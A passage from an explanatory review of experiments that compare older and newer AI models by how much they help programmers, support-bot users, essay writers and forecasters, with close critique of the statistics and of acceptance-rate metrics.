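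Time per completed task also leaves out much of the session. At an average of 334 seconds each, 3.6 completed tasks account for about 20 of the 35 minutes. People spent most of the remaining 15 minutes on problems they never solved, which the average excludes. If a better model helps someone finish a hard problem they would otherwise have skipped, the long completion time raises the average and makes the model look slower. The measure may therefore understate what the better models added.

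### How far benchmark scores predicted the gain

The three randomized models rank in the same order on HumanEval and on programmers' speed, but the gaps are not proportional. Among the chat groups, CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher on HumanEval than CodeLlama-7b, and its users were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster. The table sets CodeLlama-7b to 100, and "faster" means a reduction in time.

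| Chat version | HumanEval score | Time per task |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 100 | 100 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 119 | 77 |
| GPT-3.5 | 220 | 71 |

Most of the time saved came with a small initial rise in benchmark score, and the very large rise that followed came with little further saving. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that benchmark gains beyond a certain point may bring little practical benefit. This is plausible, because even with a very good model, a programmer still has to read the problem, describe it to the model and test the answer.

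The estimates are too imprecise to be strong evidence for this, though. The 95% interval for the first saving runs from 2.8% to 38.7%, and for the second from 24.6% faster to 11.2% slower. If every 10% rise in the benchmark score cut working time by about 3%, with no diminishing returns, the first pair of models would differ by 5% and the second by 17%. Both figures lie inside the published intervals.

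The two estimates also share a group, the roughly 30 people who used CodeLlama-34b through chat. They are the faster group in the first comparison and the slower group in the second. If they happened to be quick programmers, that alone would enlarge the first gap and shrink the second, which is the pattern in the table.

HumanEval, the benchmark used to rank the models, consists of algorithmic puzzles, the one kind of work where having a model did not seem to help. This is also a reason not to expect gains in proportion to HumanEval scores. For all the models combined, AI cut the time for data tasks by about 28% and for changes to existing code by about 13%, but people with AI took about 12% longer on the puzzles. The researchers call this evidence suggestive.

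As in Merali's consulting experiment, a model's score when tested alone is a poor predictor of how many minutes an upgrade will save its users or how many points it will add to their scores.

### Accepted suggestions and stated preference

Companies that run coding assistants can't easily observe how long a task would have taken with another model. They can count how often users accept suggestions, and Mozannar and colleagues tested whether that count is a reasonable substitute. Autocomplete users accepted 15% of suggestions from GPT-3.5, 9% from CodeLlama-7b and 5% from CodeLlama-34b. In the chat groups, the share of messages from which people copied code followed the same order, at 35%, 29% and 27%. The larger CodeLlama ranked last on both measures, although its users worked faster than those of the smaller one.

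An acceptance rate doesn't measure how useful the accepted suggestions are or how much time users spend on the rejected ones. Suppose two hypothetical models each make 100 suggestions, and reading and rejecting one takes a second. Users of the first model accept nine suggestions that save 10 seconds each, so they gain 90 seconds and lose 91. Users of the second accept five that save 40 seconds each, so they gain 200 seconds and lose 95, a net saving of 105 seconds despite the lower acceptance rate.

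Participants accepted suggestions far more often when they requested them with a hotkey than when the suggestions appeared automatically. Among requested suggestions, CodeLlama-34b seemed to do better than CodeLlama-7b. Some participants complained that its suggestions ignored the surrounding code. Its chat version also responded slightly more slowly, which may be due as much to the company hosting the model as to the model itself.

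Participants rated chat as significantly more helpful than autocomplete, even though the two produced fairly similar results for any given model. Users of CodeLlama-34b's autocomplete reported the most frustration of any group, 13.5 on a 20-point scale, compared with 9.6 for people who had no AI.

*The RealHumanEval* provides weaker evidence that preference and productivity diverge than its abstract suggests. GPT-3.5 came first on speed, acceptance and copying. Only the two CodeLlama models change order between measures, and the difference between their acceptance rates, 9% and 5%, could well be chance (p = 0.19). There are good reasons to distrust acceptance rates, but a ranking of three models can do little to confirm them. The session data and analysis code are available on the project page.

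### When the newer tool is an agent

All participants in RealHumanEval used the same editor. Only the model differed among the autocomplete groups, and the same was true among the chat groups. Such a comparison has become harder to arrange because many programmers now use coding agents, which open files, run commands and correct their own errors without waiting for the user at each step. A trial that gives one group an agent and the other an older assistant changes the model, the interface and the division of labour at once.

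*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared GitHub Copilot with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, in April and May 2025. Copilot completes code as the user types, and it answers questions in a chat panel. The 20 participants were students who used Copilot at least weekly and had never used an agent. Each student spent 40 minutes with each tool, in random order and on the same type of task. The tasks were harder than RealHumanEval's and included fixing bugs in large public code libraries. For four of the six tasks, the researchers deliberately chose problems that OpenHands had failed to solve alone.

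Solutions were correct 25% of the time with Copilot and 60% of the time with OpenHands (p = 0.02). The paper calls this a 35% increase, but it is an increase of 35 percentage points, and the OpenHands rate is 2.4 times the Copilot rate. The standard errors are consistent with 20 attempts per tool, which would mean about 5 correct solutions with Copilot and 12 with OpenHands.

The saving in effort is less convincing. Correct solutions took 25.1 minutes of the user's time with Copilot and 12.5 with OpenHands, but the researchers counted all the time from start to finish for Copilot and only the time when the agent had stopped and the user was reading its output or writing the next message for OpenHands. With the agent's working time included, OpenHands took 27.9 minutes, slightly longer than Copilot. The 12.6-minute saving in user time benefits programmers who do something else while the agent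 runs, but participants had nothing else to do, and one described "just kind of sitting there".

The two averages also come from different sets of solutions. Nobody solved either data-analysis problem with Copilot, so only the agent's average includes solutions to those problems. With so few correct solutions in each average, a direct comparison would not reach the usual significance threshold. The published p-value of 0.01 comes from a statistical model that adjusts for which problem was being solved.

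The language model probably accounts for little of the jump from 25% to 60%. OpenHands always ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. Copilot users could choose that model for the chat panel, or GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro or o3-mini, which Chen and colleagues regarded as similarly proficient. The researchers did not control the choice, and they broke down the results by task, experience, Copilot use and order, but not by model. So Copilot, the older-style tool, may sometimes have run on a weaker model than OpenHands and sometimes on an equal or better one.

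The differences between the tools were much clearer. OpenHands could browse the web, which the data-analysis problems required. It also installed the software each project needed, a task that took one participant about eight of their 40 minutes with Copilot. The distinction between assistant and agent was also unclear, because Copilot's chat panel had an agent mode that participants could select.

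Researchers need to test both models in both tools to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the interface. The hypothetical success rates below show why a single comparison can't separate them.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | 25% | 35% |
| Agent | 20% | 60% |

In a trial that compares the older model in the chat assistant with the newer model in the agent, the difference is 35 points. Upgrading the model adds 10 points in the assistant and 40 in the agent. Switching to the agent subtracts 5 points with the older model, perhaps because nobody catches its mistakes before it builds on them, and adds 25 with the newer one. There is no single correct way to divide the 35 points between the model and the tool, because the agent is useful only when the model is good enough.

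*Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) identifies five things that can vary when researchers compare coding agents: the software around the model, the user's configuration of that software, the model, the tasks, and who answers the agent's questions during a session. It adds that the software can change within a short period while keeping the same product name. Chen and colleagues used versions 0.35 to 0.38 of OpenHands during their study, though they report only minor changes between them.

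The students also knew Copilot well but had not used an agent before, so practice favoured Copilot and any novelty effect favoured the agent. They solved more than twice as many problems with the agent, yet they were not significantly more satisfied with it and on average leaned towards keeping Copilot. Asking them which tool they preferred would therefore have been a poor way to find out which one helped them fix more bugs.

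### No recent trial across model generations

No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned programmers to successive generations of a model and measured how much work they finished. The usual control is still work without AI, as in the experiments that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues review. METR, however, has found that control arm hard to fill.

Live product tests come closest to filling the gap. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes randomly assigning users to different models with everything else held constant, but the outcomes include accepted suggestions and continued use, not finished work. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) collected satisfaction ratings in a live test of OpenHands with about 15,000 users. They found that ratings and benchmark scores differed in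 opposite directions between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. The mismatch is more striking than any in RealHumanEval, but it concerns satisfaction, which can be only loosely related to results, as it was for the students who used OpenHands.

Another option is to collect many trials with no-AI arms and see whether those with newer models report larger effects. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) was meant to include such a comparison for programming, but its researchers dropped it because the model specifications varied too much and several studies did not report exactly which model participants had used.

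The closest evidence on finished work comes from the suspension of Fable 5, an Anthropic model. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) compares how many pull requests (proposed code changes) the same developers got merged per week with and without access to Fable 5. They did not get more merged when they had Fable 5, the higher-scoring model. Developers who lost access could presumably turn to another model, so the result is closer to a measure of the difference between models than of the total effect of AI assistance.

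The suspension was not randomized, and the estimate depends on the assumption that Fable 5's users would otherwise have followed the same trend as other developers. A merged pull request with a one-line correction also counts the same as one with a month's redesign. If developers used the better model to attempt larger changes, or put off the hard ones until it came back, they could have gained a good deal from it without merging more pull requests per week.

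## Replacing the model inside a working product

Companies that sell AI assistants regularly randomize their users between models to decide whether to release a new one. In such an upgrade test, or A/B test, one group keeps the current model while another gets its possible successor in the same product. The current model is the older-model arm, and the difference between the groups is the increment. Companies usually don't tell users which model they have, which limits expectancy effects. They also have little reason to take the assistant away from paying customers, so these tests rarely include a no-AI arm.

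*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes tests that Microsoft ran on small random samples of VS Code users for 5 to 14 days each. The results show why the rest of the product has to stay the same when the model is replaced. Users dismissed 12% more suggestions than before when Microsoft replaced only the model, but 10% fewer when it also changed how the editor handled suggestions. Both results were only just significant, but in a further test that kept the model fixed, a single change to the editor cut dismissals by 22%.

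### A support bot with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or a flowchart

Peng, Swiatek and colleagues (2023), in *AI Revolution on Chat Bot*, ran an early test of this kind on a bot that helped Microsoft's own developers with login and access problems. In the existing version, users clicked through a flowchart of menus to find a link to a document. The new version let them type a question, and GPT-4 answered it from the same documents. From May to July 2023, the researchers randomly assigned each session to one of the two versions. From July to October they added a third version that ran on GPT-3.5.

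Dissatisfied users could escalate their question to a human engineer. They did so in 99 of 578 sessions with the flowchart (17.1%) and in 66 of 835 sessions with either GPT bot (7.9%). The escalation rate was 9.2 percentage points lower with the GPT bots (written as "9.2 percentage" in the paper's introduction), a relative reduction of 54%.

Escalations can fall without more problems being solved, because users who give up or believe a wrong answer don't escalate either. The paper does not report how often the answers were correct. The rates also leave out the 57% of sessions in which the user never engaged with the bot. A session with a GPT bot counted as engaged if the user asked a question and got a reply, but a flowchart session counted if the user used any of its functions, so the remaining sessions may not be fully comparable.

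Because the researchers randomized sessions rather than people, a user who failed with the flowchart could open a new session and get GPT-4. They checked for this effect using a month of data that identified users. In first sessions alone, escalation rates were 20.4% with the flowchart and 6.3% with the GPT bots, so repeat visits probably don't explain the result.

Replacing menus with free text changes the interface as well as the technology, so only the much smaller comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tests a model upgrade. Users escalated 19 of 190 sessions with GPT-4 (10.0%) and 17 of 203 with GPT-3.5 (8.4%), a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.58). The paper gives no confidence interval, but these counts imply a 95% interval from about 4 points fewer escalations with GPT-4 to 7 points more. By the sample-size formula given earlier, about 200 sessions per version give 80%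 power only for a difference of roughly 8 points, so GPT-4 would have had to prevent nearly every escalation that occurred with GPT-3.5 for the comparison to detect an improvement reliably.

A question cost 7.5 cents with GPT-4 and 0.3 cents with GPT-3.5, and Peng and colleagues call GPT-3.5 more cost-efficient provided that the two give a similar experience. The trial can't establish that they do. Each escalation takes an engineer about ten minutes. If that time is worth $10 (an assumption), GPT-4 recovers its extra 7.2 cents per question by preventing one more escalation in every 140 questions, a difference of 0.7 percentage points. Detecting a difference that small would take roughly 25,000 engaged sessions per version, and the bot had 1,413 in five months.

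The two waves also show why both models need to run at the same time. Subtracting the second wave from the totals leaves 30 escalations in 442 GPT-4 sessions (6.8%) in the first wave, compared with 10.0% in the second. Had Microsoft switched from GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 in July and compared the two periods, GPT-4 would have appeared better.

### Successive models in Copilot and Cursor

Code-completion tools have enough users for trials to detect much smaller differences. GitHub's *The road to better completions*, a 2025 post about Copilot's code-completion model, announced a 12% higher acceptance rate, 20% more "accepted and retained characters" and 35% lower latency (the delay before a response arrives). Retained characters are those still in place a short time after the user accepts them. The post gives no number of participants, length of participation or margins of error.

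In another 2025 post, GitHub reported on three successive models for Copilot's next edit suggestions, which propose changes to code the programmer has already written. It compared each with the model then in use. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reported on a new model for Tab, the equivalent feature in the code editor Cursor. The table gives the companies' own figures, treated here as relative changes. The last column multiplies the first two to estimate the change in the number of suggestions users accepted.

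| New model | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions accepted (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |

In three of the four releases, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, and the acceptance rate rose because they saw fewer unwanted ones. This may well be an improvement, since unwanted suggestions are distracting. Copilot users also hid suggestions less often with each new model.

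A company can raise its tool's acceptance rate without improving the model's code. In live tests described in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), researchers added a filter that held back unpromising suggestions. The acceptance rate went up, but the tool completed a smaller share of users' code.

Cursor trained its model on whether users accepted its suggestions. In the simplified version described in its post, the model receives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model learns to show nothing when p is below 25%. A higher acceptance rate is therefore evidence that the training worked, but only weak evidence that programmers got more done.

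Cursor's comparison model is also hard to identify. The company releases new versions to users throughout the day, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release each one and collect the data for the next. The post does not say which version counts as the "previous model", or whether Cursor randomly assigned users to the new or previous model.

### Accepted code and finished work

Measuring retained characters is a partial remedy, because it counts only the text that users keep after accepting it. When Microsoft tested replacing only the model, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (+2.9%, with a margin of 7.5 points either way), but the number of characters retained after 30 seconds fell by 13%.

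Microsoft acknowledges in its report that longer suggestions raise the measure even if users keep the same proportion of each one. A model that writes ten lines where three would do can therefore score well. Microsoft counts the retained characters 30 seconds and five minutes after acceptance, long before most code has been reviewed.

*Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) used a measure closer to finished work. In a blind test with 29,000 Google developers, it compared the company's Gemini model with a version trained further on Google's internal code and documents. The specialized version needed 23% fewer iterations per turn of conversation, and its code survived about 17% more often. Code that survives is more likely to be useful than code that developers accept and then delete. But these results don't show whether the developers finished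 more projects or finished them sooner, and they again come from a company testing its own model.

### When the successor is also faster

Comparing a product's old and new models can't separate the effect of better suggestions from the effect of faster ones when an upgrade changes both. GitHub's 2025 completion model was better trained and also responded 35% faster. GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding* (2023) reports 6% higher acceptance and 13% lower latency after an earlier upgrade.

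A code suggestion has to appear before the programmer resumes typing. *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (2024) reports that a suggestion from Meta's coding assistant becomes invalid as soon as the user types another character, and that long suggestions could take over two seconds to generate.

Suppose two models write exactly the same suggestions, but one takes 0.6 seconds to produce each one and the other takes 0.4. A programmer pauses 1,000 times. Of these pauses, 500 last 0.3 seconds, 100 last one second and 400 last three seconds. She needs half a second to read a suggestion and accepts 30% of those she reads. Neither model responds within the shortest pauses. In the one-second pauses, the slower model leaves her 0.4 seconds to read and the faster one leaves her 0.6, so she has time to read only the faster model's suggestions.

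| | Slower model | Faster model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 500 | 500 |
| Suggestions read | 400 | 500 |
| Suggestions accepted | 120 | 150 |
| Acceptance rate | 24% | 30% |

The acceptance rate and the number of retained characters both rise by a quarter although the code is identical, so measuring retained characters doesn't solve the problem.

It is unclear how large this effect is in practice. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023) reports that acceptance of Meta's suggestions fell when latency rose, but this finding was observational. Microsoft came closer to isolating speed when it kept the same model and switched off an improvement that made it respond faster. Suggestions took 11% longer to appear. Users saw 8% fewer suggestions and accepted 8% fewer, so the acceptance rate hardly changed, and retained characters showed no clear change. Switching off the improvement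 also shortened the model's responses, so the test did not change speed alone. In another test, Microsoft removed a 200-millisecond delay before the editor displayed stored suggestions and found no significant gain, though the margin of error on accepted suggestions was about 12 points either way.

*Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) deliberately delayed suggestions, and acceptance rose from 4.9% to 15.4%. The study compared successive periods rather than randomized groups, and the second period had far fewer suggestions, so the size of the increase is unreliable. An increase is plausible if the delay mostly removed suggestions that would have interrupted people while they were typing. Lower latency can therefore raise or lower acceptance, depending on which additional suggestions people see.

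*Diff Diffusion* (2026) compared a new type of edit-prediction model with a conventional one in a live editor. Acceptance rates were similar, but with the new model users accepted 9.6% more lines and median latency was 39% lower. The extra lines could come from longer suggestions or from more suggestions arriving in time.

Researchers could separate the two effects by adding a third group that uses the new model slowed to the old one's speed. The difference between the old model and the slowed new one would reflect the quality and length of the suggestions, and the rest of the difference between the old and new models would come from speed. A customer choosing between the products benefits from both, but a reader who wants to know whether the newer model writes better code needs the first figure.

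### Which results companies publish

In the summer before its November 2025 release, GitHub tested nearly thirty candidate models and found none good enough to replace the current one. Its post gives results only for the models it released. Choosing models by their test results tends to exaggerate their advantage, because a model that scored well by chance is more likely to be chosen.

The 7.5-point margin of error in Microsoft's later test of accepted suggestions gives an idea of how large an apparent gain luck could produce. If thirty candidates were all exactly as good as the current model and each went through a test that precise, the luckiest would look about 8% better on average. The increases of 23% to 28% in the table are much larger, so luck alone probably doesn't explain them, but nobody outside the companies can check without margins of error.

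Microsoft's report discloses more than the blog posts. It plots results for 20 of the 24 candidate models, including many that Microsoft rejected, and omits four whose tests Microsoft stopped early. It also notes that the 10% fall in dismissals is not significant after correction for the 12 outcomes measured. But the published results come from the same tests Microsoft used to choose the models, which tends to exaggerate the improvements. Testing each chosen model again on a fresh sample of users would remove that source of exaggeration.

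## Writers given a base model or an instruction-tuned one

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, looked at whether essay writers write more alike when they all take suggestions from the same model. One of the comparison arms used an older model. Upgrade tests of coding assistants can't detect this effect because they count how much of a model's output each user keeps, and the effect appears only across users.

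That older model was a base model, which only continues a text. Instruction tuning turns a base model into an assistant through further training, often on both sample answers and human ratings. For the ratings, people compare several outputs, and the training rewards the kind they prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced the InstructGPT models, which OpenAI made from GPT-3 in this way.

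Tuning a model toward preferred answers could plausibly make different people's writing more alike. If a model suggests each of five arguments equally often, two writers who each accept one suggestion get the same argument 20% of the time. If tuning raises the most preferred argument to 80% and leaves the other four at 5% each, they get the same argument 65% of the time.

### Three hundred essays in one editor

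Padmakumar and He hired 38 native English speakers from the United States through the freelancing site Upwork, all with some experience in writing or copyediting. They wrote argumentative essays of about 300 words on questions from a *New York Times* series for students, such as whether college athletes should be paid. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, in random order and each on a different topic. Each writer completed one to three sessions. This produced ten essays per topic in each condition, or 300 in total.

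Both models ran in the same editor, CoAuthor. When a writer pressed tab, the editor offered five short continuations of the text, and the writer could accept and edit one or reject them all. This interface suits a comparison with a base model because nobody had to type instructions, which would have needed different phrasing for the two models. The researchers also used the same randomness settings for both models and set them high to avoid suppressing variety.

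Writers had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay, and the instructions encouraged them to ask more often, so they probably relied on the models more than they would have otherwise. With either model, they made nine or ten requests per essay and accepted a suggestion about 70% of the time. GPT-3 contributed 36% of the characters in an essay and InstructGPT 32%, so any extra similarity with InstructGPT can't come from writers taking more text from it.

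### Measuring how alike two essays are

The researchers first had another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, condense each essay into about seven key points. They then compared every pair of essays on the same topic using Rouge-L, a score from 0 to 1. It reflects the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come in between. An essay's homogenization score is its average similarity to the others on its topic:

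homogenization = sum of similarities to the other essays ÷ number of other essays

The score for a condition is the average over all its essays.

Suppose three essays each make one point: "Schools should teach personal finance", "Schools should teach critical thinking" and "Friendships matter more than grades". The first two share three words out of five, so their similarity is 0.6, and the third shares none with either. Each essay's score is its average similarity to the other two, so the first two score (0.6 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.3, the third scores 0, and the group's average is 0.2. If the third writer accepts a suggestion and changes the point to "Schools should teach social skills", every pair has a similarity of 0.6 and the group's average rises to 0.6.

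The example also shows a weakness in this measure, since the three essays recommend three different subjects and all of their measured similarity comes from a stock opening. Padmakumar and He therefore added a second measure, BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare words by their meaning in context. They applied both measures to the key points and the full essays.

| | Alone | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | GPT-3's increase as a share of InstructGPT's |
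|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key points, Rouge-L | 0.1536 | 0.1578 | 0.1660 | 34% |
| Key points, BERTScore | 0.6305 | 0.6284 | 0.6437 | −16% |
| Full essays, Rouge-L | 0.1498 | 0.1523 | 0.1621 | 20% |
| Full essays, BERTScore | 0.6044 | 0.6130 | 0.6318 | 31% |

Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than essays in either other condition, on all four measures. On the main measure (first row), similarity was 8% higher with InstructGPT than among people writing alone. With GPT-3 it was 3% higher than among people writing alone, but this difference was not significant.

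Besides calculating the overlap score, which rose by 8%, the researchers grouped near-identical key points and counted how many distinct ones remained. With a fairly strict definition of "near-identical", 5.9% of the key points were repeats when people wrote alone, 7.3% with GPT-3 and 12.3% with InstructGPT. With the loosest definition, the figures were 46%, 49% and 51%. Compared with writing alone, InstructGPT therefore roughly doubled repetition under the stricter definition and raised it by about a tenth under the loosest.

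Some of the repetition came from restating the essay questions. Eight of the ten most common five-word phrases in the InstructGPT essays come straight from the questions, such as "selfish to pursue risky sports", compared with only three of the ten in the unaided essays. A model that often restates the question makes essays overlap without making the writers' opinions more alike. This probably inflates the measures that count shared words, but it can't easily explain the whole effect, because BERTScore and the count of distinct key points moved in the same direction.

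Writers don't seem to have produced better essays in return. Raters scored ten essays from each condition for relevance, grammar and depth and found no clear differences, though ten is too few to rule out a modest improvement. Merali's consultants likewise got similar grades with weak and strong models.

### What the GPT-3 arm added

The GPT-3 arm makes it much less likely that machine suggestions in general caused the 8% rise Padmakumar and He found with InstructGPT. GPT-3 users made just as many requests in the same editor and kept slightly more of the model's text, yet their essays were much closer to the unaided ones. Had Padmakumar and He compared only InstructGPT with writing alone, they would have found the same rise and could easily have blamed suggestions in general, since repeatedly stopping to read five proposed continuations might push anyone towards the obvious.

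The no-AI arm was just as necessary. Without it, the researchers would still have seen similarity rise by 5% from GPT-3 to InstructGPT, but they could not have ruled out that GPT-3's stranger suggestions had made essays unusually varied and that the InstructGPT essays were no more alike than essays written without AI.

Padmakumar and He also conclude that writing with GPT-3 does not increase homogenization, but the evidence for this is weaker, since a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. Essays written with GPT-3 were more alike than unaided ones on three of the four measures, and the increase was between a fifth and a third of InstructGPT's. GPT-3 accounts for more than half of the loss of distinct key points when they are counted most loosely. The results suggest that most of the effect came with the newer model and that the older one had little or no effect.

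In tests within single topics, GPT-3 essays differed significantly from unaided ones on the main measure for five of the ten topics, but some of these differences may be due to chance. The tests treat the ten scores in each group as independent, although the similarity between two essays counts towards both of their scores. By a rough calculation, the true margins of error are between 1.4 and 2.3 times as wide as the tests imply. The main finding about InstructGPT has better support. A permutation test, which reshuffles whole essays between conditions to see how large a gap chance would produce, also showed significantly fewer distinct key points with InstructGPT than in either other condition.

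The editor recorded every keystroke, so the researchers could separate the model's text from the writer's. The extra similarity came mainly from the model's text. Key points that InstructGPT supplied were more alike than those from GPT-3, while the points people wrote themselves were about equally varied with either model. So there was little sign that writers had started to imitate the model, at least within sessions of under an hour.

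### Whether instruction tuning was the cause

Padmakumar and He describe their two models as a base model and one tuned on human feedback, and suggest that the tuning may have reduced diversity. If tuning were the only difference between the models, the difference in their results would measure its effect. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, this was true of the original InstructGPT models, which have the same architecture as GPT-3 and differ from it only in their additional training on human data.

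The trial, however, used a later release, text-davinci-003. Microsoft's *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?*, a support answer that relays OpenAI's list of models, places it in the GPT-3.5 series, which OpenAI trained on a mixture of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. It improves on text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned from a different base model, code-davinci-002. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* cites the OpenAI researcher Jan Leike as saying that text-davinci-003 is largely equivalent, but not identical, to the InstructGPT models. The comparison arm, davinci, was the original GPT-3. The two arms therefore differed in underlying model and training data as well as in tuning.

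Tuning is still the most likely cause. The five continuations that InstructGPT offered at a time had an average similarity of 0.20, compared with 0.11 for GPT-3's. Padmakumar and He also cite earlier work in which tuning on human feedback made a model's outputs less varied. There is no such obvious reason for training on code to make essay suggestions more alike. But isolating the effect of tuning would require comparing a base model with its own tuned version, such as code-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003.

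The randomness setting could also have affected the result. A tuned model usually concentrates its probability on fewer continuations, so it produces less variety than a base model at the same setting. The trial measured the effect of tuning at only one setting. A higher setting for InstructGPT might have recovered some of the lost diversity, though perhaps with odder suggestions.

### Four models and five tasks

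An earlier Stanford project compared a more closely matched pair of base and tuned models. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) developed HALIE, a framework for testing models together with their users. The study compared the base model Davinci with TextDavinci, an earlier tuned release from the GPT-3 series. It also included TextBabbage, a much smaller tuned model, and Jumbo, a base model from AI21 Labs. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used the models for conversation, quiz questions, crosswords, summaries and metaphors in 1,015 recorded sessions. Within each task, every model ran in the same interface.

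The summarizing task shows how the ranking of models can change once people work with them. Ten times per session, a model wrote a one-sentence summary of a news article, the user corrected it, and the system added the corrected version to the model's prompt as an example for the next article. Outside readers rated a sample of the uncorrected summaries. "Consistent" in the table means that the article supported everything in the summary.

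| | Rated consistent by outside readers | Words users changed per summary | Helpfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBabbage | 89% | 16.3 | 3.40 |
| TextDavinci | 65% | 12.4 | 4.20 |
| Davinci | 57% | 14.2 | 3.80 |
| Jumbo | 56% | 15.1 | 3.30 |

Outside readers rated TextBabbage highest, yet its users had to change the most words. Its summaries copied much longer stretches of the article than the other models' did. A copied sentence is almost certainly accurate, but it may not be what the user wants in a summary.

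Lee and colleagues present this as a disagreement between outside judges and users, but their appendix suggests that the conflict is between accuracy and usefulness as a first draft. Users also rated TextBabbage's summaries as the most consistent, at 75% compared with 50–57% for the other models, so they apparently agreed that the small model was accurate and rewrote its work anyway. As the examples accumulated during a session, people changed less and less of TextDavinci's text and more and more of TextBabbage's, a trend that ratings of single summaries can't capture.

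Researchers running a trial with an older-model arm can therefore mislabel the arms if they test the models without users. If they had used consistency to identify the weaker model, they would have chosen TextDavinci as the comparison, then found that their "better" model made more work for its users.

Such reversals were uncommon. On the quiz, people using TextDavinci answered 69% of questions correctly, while people using the other three models answered 48–54% correctly. Rankings did change within some subjects. On nutrition questions, TextBabbage scored worst when answering alone but tied for best as an assistant, though each subject had only six questions. Lee and colleagues suspected that later models, which developers trained specifically for chat, had narrowed the gap between performance alone and performance with a user.

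In conversation, users judged 92% of replies from Davinci, the base model, to be specific to what they had said, compared with 83% from the instruction-tuned TextDavinci, even though TextDavinci made sense more often. When the researchers sampled five replies to someone who mentions having a cat, TextDavinci asked for the cat's name all five times. Davinci's replies varied more. It asked what kind of cat it was and requested more details, but it also gave the irrelevant reply "This sentence is false."

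In the metaphor task, 32 people wrote as many sentences as they could to express an idea such as "time is money". They accepted 71% of Davinci's suggestions and 51% of TextDavinci's. Outside judges approved of 88% of the sentences written with Davinci and 78% with TextDavinci, though this second difference was not significant. So the base model performed well in the most creative task, and the tuned one produced more generic conversation. Both results fit the explanation that tuning narrows a model's suggestions, and the two models were more closely related than those in the essay study. HALIE therefore supports this explanation, but it did not test the essay result, because Lee and colleagues did not measure whether different people's writing became more alike.

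### Later evidence on diversity

Research with newer models supports the finding that AI help can make writers more alike, but provides much less evidence about how the effect differs between models. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes the controlled studies as partial support for homogenization. Besides the essay experiment, it cites a study by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more similar. It also cites an experiment by Anderson and colleagues in which people who used a language model to generate ideas came up with more similar ideas as a group, though each felt more productive.

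*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a 2025 analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays. Each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay, and changing the prompts and settings did not remove the gap. This extends the pattern to a more capable tuned model. But GPT-4 wrote its essays alone, as did the models in most of the studies the paper reviews, so the result measures the variety in the model's own writing rather than what happens when people choose among its suggestions.

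Recent experiments with writers have mostly varied something other than the model's strength. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) compares writing without AI, with one general assistant and with two specialized ones. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) places a human at different stages of a writing process that AI otherwise carries out. These designs may help people who want to preserve variety, but they can't show whether a newer model makes writers' work more alike than an older one does.

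The original comparison has also lost much of its practical relevance, since few writers would now choose a base model. On its *davinci-002* page, OpenAI offers the model as a replacement for the original GPT-3 base models but directs most customers to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. A useful successor to the 2023 trial would compare two generations of tuned chatbot and keep the no-AI arm.

A trial of a newer model in a chat window could differ from the 2023 result in either direction. Writers in a chat window can ask for an unusual argument, which could make their essays more varied, whereas CoAuthor only offered continuations of their text. But they can also accept a whole draft. If two writers each take a third of their text from the same model, the model wrote both passages in about 11% of the possible pairs of passages from the two essays (⅓ × ⅓). If each takes 90%, the figure is 81%. A newer model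 could therefore make essays more alike because people keep more of its text, even if its suggestions were as varied as the older model's. In the 2023 trial, keystroke records showed that writers kept similar amounts of text from both models, which avoided this ambiguity.

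## Forecasters whose control group had a weaker assistant

In November 2023, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues ran the forecasting trial reported in *AI-Augmented Predictions*. It compared GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier, with the older text-davinci-003, which had been the newer model in Padmakumar and He's essay trial. They recruited 1,152 people through Prolific and analysed data from 991, after excluding those who failed an attention check or never used their assistant. Participants estimated six quantities for the end of December, such as the closing value of a US share index and the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea that month, so no model could have memorized the answers.

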